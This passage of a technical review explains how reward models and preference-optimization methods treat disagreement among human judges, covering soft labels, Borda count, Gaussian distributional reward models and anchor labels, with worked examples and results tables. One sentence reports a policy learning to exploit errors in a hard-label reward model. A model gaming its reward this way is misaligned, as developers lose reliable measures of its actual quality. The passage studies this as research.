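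Soft labels can also be used without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons and treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward of a response. Conservative DPO puts the margin $h$, the difference between the two responses' rewards, into the soft-label loss, which is lowest when the policy's implied preference equals the vote share $p$. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different loss, $-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)h\big)$. A 7-to-3 vote multiplies the margin by 0.4, and a tie multiplies it by zero, so closer votes influence the policy less. Unless the vote is tied, however, this loss keeps falling as the margin grows in the majority's favor.

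This is deliberate. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the soft-label loss reproduced the distribution of the training data, including a peak among low-reward actions, while the geometric version put more probability on high-reward actions. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* concludes that predicting preferences accurately and generating the best text are different goals, and reports better text from the geometric version in experiments with AI-generated labels. For anyone trying to preserve expert disagreement, the drawback is that the method ignores a 5-to-5 split, even if each half of the panel considers the other half's choice dangerous.

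The table shows the margin at which each method stops when there are three votes. Ordinal labels have no row because their target depends on the strength of each judge's preference.

| Training target | 10 to 0 | 7 to 3 | 5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | never stops | never stops | no majority |
| Vote share | never stops | 0.85 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, strength 0.1 | 2.94 | 2.94 | no majority |
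| Hard label with margin term | never stops | never stops | never stops |
| Geometric averaging (DPO) | never stops | never stops | no effect on training |

### Results from classifiers

Most direct comparisons of soft and hard labels involve classifiers, which assign a probability to each category, rather than reward models, which derive a preference probability from separate scores for two responses. The judges in these studies were mostly crowdworkers or people trained for the task, so the results are not evidence about professional experts either.

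*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) used politeness ratings, ChaosNLI, and 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H selected to include many contested ones. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used HateXplain, in which three crowdworkers labelled each social media post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments was sexist. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) studied tweets containing enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion.

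| Task | Judges per item | Predicting the majority label, hard → soft | Distance from the judges' distribution, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 100 | accuracy 51.8% → 55.3% | KL 0.367 → 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 on average | accuracy 52.0% → 52.0% | KL 0.430 → 0.361 |
| Contested images | about 50 | accuracy 78.5% → 78.1% | KL 0.596 → 0.406 |
| Hate speech | 3 | accuracy 69.1% → 69.1% | not reported |
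| Arabic sexism | 3 | macro-F1 0.751 → 0.751 | Manhattan distance 0.508 → 0.486 |
| Enthymemes | at least 3 | macro-F1 0.647 → 0.676 | not reported |

(Macro-F1 is a measure of classification performance that gives each class equal weight. The Manhattan distance here is twice the error in the predicted vote share.)

Soft labels brought predictions closer to the judges' distribution in every study that measured this, but they rarely improved predictions of the majority label. Singh and colleagues report that soft labels reduced KL divergence by 32% on average, but the reductions in their results table are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

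The model can matter more than the type of label. On ChaosNLI, Singh and colleagues trained a small network on top of fixed text representations, and soft labels raised the correlation between predicted and human spread from 0.130 to 0.284. Kohli fine-tuned a whole language model on the same dataset and got a correlation of 0.487 with majority labels alone.

On hate speech, soft labels made almost no difference. Accuracy on posts that divided the crowdworkers was 57.9% with hard labels and 57.7% with soft ones. A separate output for each annotator didn't raise accuracy on these posts either, so Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be solved when the labels are collected.

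Accuracy was never likely to reveal much here, however, because the test labels were themselves majority votes of three. Suppose a post has two plausible labels, and a share $p$ of the population favours the more popular one. Among panels that split 2 to 1, the chance that the majority chose the popular label is

$$\frac{3p^2(1-p)}{3p^2(1-p) + 3p(1-p)^2} = p$$

If 70% of people would call a post offensive, even a classifier that predicted this share exactly would match the recorded majority on only 70% of annotator panels. Soft labels did lower the classifier's average confidence when it was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, from 0.710 with hard labels to 0.648.

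Bazaid and Zubiaga's Arabic study compared hard and soft labels for two language models on four test sets. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators in seven of the eight comparisons on contested comments, but moved them further away in six of the eight on unanimous comments. The soft-label models were also poor at finding contested comments, and in most cases did no better on the main measure than a rule that marks every comment as contested.

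Kohli found the same pattern with heavy label smoothing, which improved predictions on contested items but worsened them on clear ones. Soft labels avoided this trade-off in the dataset with 100 votes per item. When there are only three votes, soft labels may mainly lower the model's confidence across all items, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The best result for predicting majority labels outside ChaosNLI is also the least reliable. Pastor and Oostdijk tested on 149 tweets, so the accuracy gain from 66.9% to 68.9% amounts to about three tweets. Their soft labels came from the Dawid–Skene method rather than from vote shares. This method assumes that each item has one true label and estimates its probability from each annotator's apparent reliability. The soft-label model also had a different loss function, and Pastor and Oostdijk acknowledge that they cannot isolate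 the effect of disagreement.

Gains from relabelling a dataset can be mistaken for a benefit of soft labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compares image classifiers trained on a dataset's original labels, on new majority labels and on new soft labels. In one case, accuracy on images that people agreed about was 20 percentage points higher with the new soft labels than with the original labels, but relabelling alone accounted for 14 of those points.

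### Results from reward models

Fang and colleagues trained some Bradley–Terry reward models on vote shares and others on majority labels from the same four datasets, then tested them on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The table gives the RewardBench results for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

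| Training data | Model size | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, hard | Brier, soft | Brier, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
| PersonalLLM | 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.239 | 0.270 |
| MultiPref | 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |
| HelpSteer2 | 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.130 | 0.141 |

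Across both benchmarks, soft labels gave the better Brier score in 10 of these 12 comparisons, though one of those gains was negligible. Accuracy was higher with soft labels in six comparisons, lower in five and the same in one. With the 1B model and MultiPref, the soft-label model chose the right response less often than a coin toss would.

A better Brier score does not mean that these models learned how people split, because both benchmarks record only one winner per pair and so have no vote shares to match. A model that gave every pair a 50% chance would score 0.25, and several of the soft-label models, including the one trained on MultiPref at 1B, scored worse. Much of their advantage over hard-label models comes from being less confident when wrong. The comparison is also weak evidence about experts, since most of the votes came from crowdworkers, contractors or, in PersonalLLM, other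 reward models.

Lower confidence may still be useful in policy training. Fang and colleagues used their MultiPref reward models to train a 1B policy and scored its responses with a separate, stronger reward model. With the hard-label model, the scores soon fell as the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward. The soft-label model did not cause the same rapid decline. When used only to pick the best of several responses, the two reward models performed about equally well. These tests measured average quality, so they do not show whether the policy reflected any of the panel's disagreement.

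### What one score per response cannot express

A reward model scores each response separately, so its margins have to add up, a constraint that ordinary classifiers do not have. Suppose the ten specialists also consider answer C, which refers the patient to a colleague. Four rank the answers A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Seven of the ten then prefer A to B, and seven prefer B to C. A reward model that fits both votes has two margins of 0.847, which add up to a margin of 1.69 between A and C. It therefore predicts that 84% of specialists prefer A to C, but only 40% do. With soft labels for all three pairs, training would produce a compromise that matches none of them.

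Even with only two responses, the soft-label loss depends on the votes only through the vote share $p$. A 5-to-5 split therefore gives a margin of 0 whether the specialists find the answers interchangeable or dangerous. Adding judges would not distinguish these cases, because 0 is the correct margin in both. Fang and colleagues found that vote shares produced smaller margins than majority labels did, as the loss function implies. But a small margin is a poor guide to whether a pair divides the panel, because specialists who find the answers interchangeable can produce one too.

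## Reward models that predict a mean and a variance

In the three-answer example, no set of scores fits every vote share, so training finds the closest fit, which is 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.13 for C. These scores predict that 53% of specialists prefer A to B, 53% prefer B to C, and 57% prefer A to C. The reward model therefore ranks A above C, although six of the ten specialists prefer C to A.

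In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues identified the voting rule behind such compromises and proposed a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. They intended the variance to show where people disagree. Later work has found that comparisons alone do not determine how large the variance should be. The main remedy so far takes the missing information from other AI models.

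### Ordinary reward models rank by Borda count

The Borda count of a response is the average vote share it wins against the candidates:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of candidate responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The sum includes $a$ itself, which counts as a tie and adds 0.5. In the three-answer example, the counts are 0.53 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.47 for C. The reward model learned the same order.

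Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this always happens when hidden context affects the votes and the model sees only the responses. The reason lies in the gradient of the soft-label loss, which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the optimum (and ignoring regularization), these differences add up to zero for each response:

$$\sum_{b \neq a}\big[\sigma(r_a - r_b) - p(a,b)\big] = 0$$

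Each response's total predicted wins therefore equal its total actual wins, though the two can differ for individual pairs. A higher score means more predicted wins, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. The identity is much older than RLHF, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

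The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. Real reward models compute all their scores with the same parameters. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a proof that, because of this, a linear reward model can rank response A above response B even when every judge prefers B. Training therefore only approximates Borda count, and the approximation can be poor.

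### How Borda count departs from average utility

One natural standard for a reward is average utility, or how much people value a response on average. The table adapts a numerical example from Siththaranjan and colleagues to a panel of ten specialists. It shows how much each specialist values three answers.

| Answer | Specialists 1–6 | Specialists 7–9 | Specialist 10 | Average utility | Borda count |
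|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

A has by far the highest average utility and beats both B and C by 6 votes to 4. But B beats C by 9 to 1, which gives B a higher Borda count than A, so a reward model trained on these vote shares scores B highest.

The outcome depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If A and B were the only candidates, A would win with 60% of the vote. Including a response can therefore change which of two others gets the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer. Each extra copy of C would further help B.

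Borda count also gives experts a reason to vote tactically if they know how developers will use their votes. If two of the six specialists who prefer A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's lead over C would shrink from 9–1 to 7–3. B's Borda count would fall to 0.53, and A would come first.

Majority labels produce yet another ranking. When developers replace each vote share with the majority winner before training, the reward model ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the table, A wins both its contests and comes first. Moving from hard to soft labels can reverse the order of two answers as well as change the margin between them.

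In another description of Borda count, Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each person's utility for a response with its percentile among the candidates, then average the percentiles. Specialists 1 to 6 value A at 10, but they could value it at 4 or at 1,000 without changing its Borda count, because it would still be their first choice.

This matters most when a minority has a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income customers. Those customers would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students, while the low-income minority needs the information badly. The training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, even though mentioning them would give higher average utility. They note, however, that giving more weight to people with the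 most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

The two rules agree if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably behaved distribution for every response. The reward model then ranks responses by average utility. Random slips of attention might meet these conditions. Disagreement over a treatment that one group of specialists considers dangerous and the rest consider routine does not, because opinions on it vary much more than opinions on other treatments.

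*The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that standard training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences instead of a plain one when each person's utility is a linear function of a response's features and those features follow a normal distribution. Each person's weight is the average slope of the sigmoid at their utility differences between responses. The slope is 0.25 when someone is indifferent and 0.045 when the difference is 3, so people with strong preferences count for less.

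How much average utility could this cost? *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves an upper limit on the ratio between the best available average utility and that of the Borda winner:

$$\left(\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}\right)^2$$

Utilities here run from 0 to 1, and $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. When $\eta = 1$, someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.17. When $\eta = 5$, the same person picks it 99% of the time, and the limit is 6.4. The guarantee weakens as people become more consistent because their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer a response. If a noisy judge chooses A 60% of the time on one question and 90% on another, the difference suggests a stronger preference on the second. A perfectly consistent judge would choose A every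 time on both, so the two preferences would look equally strong.

### Why no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone

A better algorithm would not solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.4) that no method that learns only from comparisons, however many it has, can always rank responses by average utility. Their proof uses only two responses and two hypothetical populations.

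Two populations can both split 50–50 between answers A and B even though B is better on average in one and A is better in the other. Suppose everyone values A at 0. In the first population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B's average is 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so B's average is −1. A deterministic algorithm given only people's preferences between A and B must rank the answers the same way for both populations, so it is wrong about one of them.

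The theorem covers soft labels, hard labels and any distributional reward model trained only on comparisons. It assumes that each comparison comes from a fresh, anonymous draw of the hidden context, so it need not hold for richer data. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, given some assumptions about its structure. Response times can also indicate how strongly people feel.

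### A mean and a variance for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. The distribution represents how the response's value changes with the hidden context. In the Gaussian version, the distribution is a bell curve, and the network outputs its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation. The standard deviation for answer A is written $\sigma_A$, which is different from the sigmoid function $\sigma(\cdot)$.

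To predict a vote, the model treats the two scores as independent draws from their bell curves. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, with mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$. The probability that A wins is the probability that this difference is positive:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

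The loss for a comparison that A won is the negative logarithm of this probability, $-\log\Phi\big((\mu_A-\mu_B)/\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Suppose A has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, while B has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The denominator is $\sqrt{4 + 0.25} = 2.06$, and $\Phi(1/2.06)$ is 69%, close to the 7-to-3 vote in the clinical case. If A's standard deviation were also 0.5, the same gap between the means would give 92%. So the model can predict a close vote either by bringing the means together, as a Bradley–Terry model does, or by increasing a standard deviation.

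A single pair is not enough to determine which is right, because means 0.34 apart with standard deviations of 0.5 also give 69%. Determining this requires comparing a response with several others. The table gives the predicted chance that A, with a mean of 1, beats opponents that have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Opponent's mean | A's standard deviation is 0.5 | A's standard deviation is 2 |
|---|---|---|
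| −1 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 0 | 92% | 69% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 17% |

A divisive answer loses some votes to poor answers and wins some against excellent ones. A reward model must learn this pattern either from data that compares a response with both better and worse ones, or from similar responses to other prompts. Models trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 rely heavily on similar responses because these datasets consist of pairs.

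The row of 50s shows another problem, which is that when the two means are equal, the model predicts 50% whatever the standard deviations are. If ten specialists split 5 to 5 because each half considers the other's choice dangerous, the model can fit their vote perfectly with equal means and tiny standard deviations. The pairs that divide a panel most evenly can therefore provide the least information about the variance.

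### Testing the Gaussian model

The first test used artificial data with a known answer. Each alternative was a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and the hidden context was a coin flip. Below 0.8, everyone valued an alternative at $a$. From 0.8 upwards, its value was either $2a$ or 0, depending on the coin. The average utility was therefore $a$ for every alternative, so the best alternative by average utility was 1.

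Calculated from its definition, the Borda count instead climbs to 0.90 for alternatives just below 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8, and reaches only 0.55 at the best alternative. An ordinary reward model learned scores that closely followed the Borda count, as the theorem implies. The distributional models gave high variance to the alternatives above 0.8, where the coin mattered. This was an easy case, with one dimension, a single hidden variable and a sharp boundary, but it shows that comparisons can reveal where hidden context matters.

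The second test used language models and a summary statistic:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu] + \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]}$$

The numerator is the variation in predicted means across responses. The denominator is the numerator plus the average predicted variance within a response. A value near 1 means that the responses explain most of the variation in utility, and a lower value suggests hidden context.

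Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The Gaussian model's $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. The model was not given the instruction behind each label, so one would expect this drop if the variance reflected the conflict between the two instructions.

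However, the team had to construct that conflict. In the original data, models could predict the instruction from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset according to the opposite objective. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original raters 63% of the time when it followed the same objective as they did. The experiment shows that the method can detect two conflicting instructions in partly machine-made labels. It does not test whether the method can detect differences between people who follow the same instruction. The raters were also not a panel of experts.

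An $r^2$ value is also hard to interpret by itself. A second version of the method, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three datasets. It ranks the datasets in the same order as the Gaussian model, but its $r^2$ for pure harmlessness data equals the Gaussian model's $r^2$ for the mixture. A developer can use $r^2$ to compare datasets with one kind of model, but no particular value marks the point at which disagreement becomes a problem.

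The team designed the variance to represent hidden context rather than the model's own uncertainty, but the loss does not enforce that distinction. A large variance, like a predicted vote share of 0.7, may mean only that the model can't distinguish two kinds of pairs.

### The scale of the variance is arbitrary

Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten doesn't change the prediction. Answer A then has mean 10 and standard deviation 20, and B has mean 0 and standard deviation 5, but the ratio inside $\Phi$ is still 0.485, so the prediction is still 69%. Fang and colleagues state formally that, for any positive constant $c$, replacing $(\mu, \sigma)$ with $(c\mu, c\sigma)$ leaves every predicted preference unchanged, as does adding the same constant to all the means.

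A standard deviation of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and two training runs on the same votes could produce different values. Rescaling the whole model by one constant leaves $r^2$ unchanged because the constant cancels. But people compare responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could also differ from prompt to prompt without affecting any prediction. The votes therefore don't determine whether experts are more divided over answers to one clinical question than over answers to another. In practice, a network that gives similar outputs for similar prompts can't vary the multiplier freely, but this constraint comes from the network rather than the votes.

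When Fang and colleagues trained a Gaussian model on HelpSteer2, its predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, which suggests that the standard deviations added little information beyond the means. The correlation may not be an error, though, since good responses might divide people more or less than bad ones.

### The same person judges both responses

The independence assumption causes a separate error. The strict and lenient graders both prefer A, but with standard deviations of 1 and means one point apart, the predicted vote share for A is only 76%.

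Training on their votes would make the model correct its prediction by shrinking the standard deviations towards zero or pushing the means apart. Either change fits the votes, but the model's standard deviations would then describe whatever spread makes the independence formula produce the right vote share, rather than how widely people's ratings vary.

Zhang and colleagues address both problems by changing the formula and using more of what judges report. They give the difference between the two scores a variance of

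$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores. To estimate $\rho$ for a pair, they take the share of judges who called it a tie and multiply it by a constant $\eta$ (unrelated to the one above), choosing 0, 0.5 or 1 according to which works best on development data.

They also divide the score difference into five bands with fixed boundaries. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference, with matching bands below −0.5 for preferences in the other direction. Training then minimises the KL divergence between the judges' labels and the predicted probabilities of the five bands.

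Fixed boundaries settle the scale. The next table applies them, with no correlation, to the clinical pair and to the version multiplied by ten.

| Predicted label | Original scale | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 40% | 66% |
| A slightly better | 19% | 2% |
| Tie | 17% | 2% |
| B slightly better | 12% | 2% |
| B significantly better | 11% | 29% |

Both versions give A a 69% chance of scoring higher, so a panel's favourites alone could not distinguish them. Reports of ties and strength of preference could, and they also help to separate the two kinds of 5-to-5 split.

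For a single pair, the bands determine the spread of the difference but not how much of it comes from A and how much from B. Standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 fit as well as 1.46 for each. The tie rate is also a crude measure of correlation. The strict and lenient graders never call a tie, so the formula sets their correlation to 0 even though it is 1.

Some practical adjustments also affect the result. To keep training stable, Zhang and colleagues add 0.1 to every predicted standard deviation. They also add 0.05 to the probability of each label and rescale, so no label's predicted probability can exceed 84%, even when the panel is unanimous.

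The changes still improved results substantially. On 500 test pairs from each dataset, the model trained with the original Gaussian loss matched individual judges' preferences only 53.3% of the time on MultiPref and 57.4% on HelpSteer2. The revised version reached 66.4% and 68.4%, about the same as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and was also better at detecting diverging pairs. The judges in both datasets were mostly crowdworkers and contractors.

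That comparison changed the correlation term, the use of ties, the use of preference strength and the loss function at once, so it doesn't show how much the correlation term contributed. The poor result for the original loss may also be specific to the set-up. Fang and colleagues used vote shares to train a Gaussian model with the independence assumption, and it was roughly as accurate as a Bradley–Terry model on public benchmarks.

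### Two thresholds identify the mean and the variance

Fang and colleagues keep the independence assumption but fix the scale differently, by adding anchor labels to the comparisons. These labels record whether a single response's quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$, which sorts responses into three classes, roughly bad, normal and good.

Let $q_1$ be the probability that a response exceeds the low threshold and $q_2$ the probability that it exceeds the high one. Under the Gaussian model,

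$$q_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \tau_1}{\sigma}\right), \qquad q_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \tau_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which $\Phi$ equals $q_1$ and $q_2$. Then $\mu - \tau_1 = \sigma z_1$ and $\mu - \tau_2 = \sigma z_2$. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the mean:

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

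Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and that 84% of specialists place answer A above the low threshold and 50% above the high one. Then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If 97.7% place answer B above the low threshold and 2.3% above the high one, then $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = -2$, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5. These are the values in the clinical example, and multiplying them by ten would no longer fit the percentages. One threshold would not be enough to determine the mean and standard deviation, because an 84% chance of exceeding −1 fits both a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

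The algebra works for exact probabilities, but a small panel gives only rough estimates. If five of ten specialists place A above the high threshold and eight place it above the low one, the estimated standard deviation is 2.4. If nine place it above the low one, the estimate falls to 1.6. If all ten do, $z_1$ is infinite and the estimate is zero. A reward model has to avoid such errors by pooling many similar responses. Fang and colleagues therefore train on all the data together, minimising the soft-label loss on comparisons plus 0.1 times the cross-entropy loss on the three anchor classes. They also prove that the error in both outputs shrinks as the data grow, at a rate that depends on the smaller of the two sets, comparisons or anchor labels.

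In a simulation with known means and standard deviations, anchor labels helped the model recover both. The model still outperformed the plain Gaussian model with up to 40% of the anchor labels corrupted. But the simulated anchor labels came from the same distribution of utilities as the simulated votes and were corrupted at random, so a biased source of labels would be a harder test.

The experiments on real datasets used three sources of anchor labels: Skywork-Reward-V2 (an existing reward model) and two versions of the DeepSeek-V4 language model acting as judges. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, with the Brier score (lower is better) in brackets.

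| Training data and model size | Bradley–Terry, vote shares | Gaussian, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek Pro anchors | DeepSeek Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% (0.264) | 48.1% (0.264) | 67.0% (0.216) | 55.6% (0.240) | 58.6% (0.241) |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% (0.204) | 68.7% (0.219) | 74.9% (0.200) | 73.5% (0.206) | 72.7% (0.198) |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 1B | 69.1% (0.222) | 65.7% (0.237) | 71.6% (0.205) | 70.0% (0.220) | 71.5% (0.202) |
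| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% (0.239) | 70.6% (0.236) | 71.7% (0.210) | 71.7% (0.216) | 70.3% (0.223) |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% (0.203) | 78.3% (0.178) | 82.9% (0.151) | 80.7% (0.164) | 83.1% (0.158) |

Compared with the plain Gaussian model, anchors improved accuracy in 14 of these 15 cases and the Brier score in all 15. Much of the benefit remained with only half of the anchor labels. The gains were far smaller on PPE-P, the benchmark of human preferences, where accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +2.2 percentage points in the same 15 comparisons.

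### The anchor labels did not come from people

The identification proof requires anchor labels that vary as people's opinions do. If half of all specialists would place an answer above the high threshold, about half of the labels for such answers should be positive. The labels in the experiments could not reflect how people would divide, because Skywork and each DeepSeek judge gave each response only one score. The DeepSeek judges ran at a temperature of 0 to minimise randomness. The team then set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

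This changes the meaning of the variance. Suppose Skywork reliably places a certain type of answer in the middle class, and the reward model learns to give such answers a 99% chance of exceeding the low threshold and a 1% chance of exceeding the high one. With thresholds at −1 and 1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.43, however much specialists disagree about these answers. An answer that everyone likes could get a large standard deviation if Skywork's score for it is hard to predict. Training on the comparisons still moves the model's predictions towards the human vote shares, so the final variance reflects both human disagreement and the difficulty of predicting Skywork's scores.

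Another problem with the DeepSeek scores is that they weight six ratings the same way for every response: 25% each for following instructions and factual correctness, 20% for completeness, and 10% each for clarity, conciseness and safety. Zhang and colleagues found that length and detail were the most common causes of disagreement, and people who disagree about length are in effect disagreeing about the weights, which the anchor labels fix in advance.

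A simpler possible explanation for the benchmark gains is that the anchors passed on knowledge from stronger models. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench, DeepSeek Pro 86.1% and DeepSeek Flash 81.7%, all well above the 1B models in the table. Copying cannot explain all of the gains, because a 3B model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference with Flash anchors reached 83.8%, better than Flash. Pro is also a better judge than Flash but did not consistently produce better reward models. Fang and colleagues compared their method only with models that had no anchor labels, so the results don't show how much the variance contributed. A Bradley–Terry model given the same anchor labels but no variance output would be a useful control. As with the soft-label results, a good score on either benchmark is not evidence of an accurate variance, because neither benchmark contains vote shares.

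Anchor labels could come from human annotators, as Fang and colleagues mention. HelpSteer2's contractors already rated each response separately from 1 to 5, so dividing that scale into three ranges would provide several human labels per response.

Even those labels would conflict with the preference votes under this method. For the strict and lenient graders, human anchor labels imply a standard deviation of 1 for each answer. The independence formula then predicts that A gets 76% of the votes, but A actually gets 100%, which would require much smaller standard deviations or a wider gap between the means. To fit both the labels and the votes, the model would also need a correlation between the two scores, and a better estimate of it than the tie rate.

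### What the recovered variance measures

If a developer had anchor labels from real specialists and the right correlation, the variance would describe how widely specialists' ratings of a response differ. It would still combine differences in strictness, lasting differences of opinion and one-off changes of mind.

Comparisons have the same limitation. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes between two options identify only the vote share. For example, three very different populations would all produce a 7-to-3 vote on average.

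| Population | Two different specialists disagree | One specialist, asked twice, gives different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.7 | 42% | 42% |
| 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always choose A; 60% have no preference and pick at random | 42% | 30% |

A sensible developer would respond differently to each population. Averaging the votes removes noise in the first, but in the second it overrules a minority who hold a settled view. In the third, most people have no view to preserve. A Gaussian reward model trained on these votes would give the same predictions for all three, because the votes are statistically identical.

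The last column does separate them. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two disagreement rates is exactly half of what they call persistent disagreement, the part that comes from stable differences between people. Letting judges answer "no preference" identifies the undecided group, and the two measures together fully describe the disagreement on each question. Their proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's stable views. A specialist who remembers the first answer and repeats it would make the disagreement look more persistent than it is.

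The data requirements are heavy. Saravanan and colleagues used 512 anonymous votes per question, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 votes with a "no preference" option, in their simulated test of choosing the right response to each disagreement. A panel of ten specialists could not supply that much data for a single case, so a reward model would have to pool repeated judgments across many similar cases. The resulting variance would describe disagreement about a type of question more reliably than disagreement about any one answer.

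## Reward models that predict ratings, quantiles or free-form distributions

A Gaussian reward model is also limited by having only one peak, which better data would not change. Suppose five of ten specialists rate an answer 1 out of 5 because they think it would harm the patient, and the other five rate it 5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. A Gaussian with those values peaks at 3, a rating nobody gave, and puts 32% of its probability below 1 or above 5, where no rating is possible.

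Because the bell curve has the wrong shape, it predicts the wrong vote shares. The divisive answer gets 50% of the votes against an answer that every specialist rates 4, but the bell curve implies 31%. It also gets 50% against an answer that every specialist rates 2, but the bell curve implies 69%.

On a fixed scale from 1 to 5, only an even split between 1s and 5s has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so a developer could in principle recognise it from those two numbers. Milder splits are harder to recognise. A panel divided between five 2s and five 4s has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, but so does a panel where six people agree on 3 and the other four give 1, 2, 4 and 5. Many reward models have no fixed scale, so a wide distribution with one peak can have the same mean and variance as any split.

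Several newer reward models can represent distributions with two peaks. Whether a second peak means that people disagreed depends largely on the training data, especially on whether several people judged the same item.

### Learning from ratings

The most direct approach is to predict what fraction of judges would give each rating. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier that outputs five probabilities for each response, one for each point on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale. If three judges rate a response 1, 1 and 5, the target is 67% for a rating of 1 and 33% for a rating of 5. Training minimises the KL divergence between the target $q$ and the prediction $p$:

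$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{5} q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Each response had separate ratings from three to five contractors, so the classifier learned from real disagreement about individual responses. As with vote shares, the errors of such small panels average out only if the model pools ratings across many similar responses.

The classifier chooses between two responses by comparing their expected ratings. Its choices matched individual judges' preferences 65.9% of the time, slightly less than the 68.4% for the same team's Gaussian model. It finds divisive responses using the predicted probabilities of the extreme ratings, 1 and 5, which a Gaussian model does not provide.

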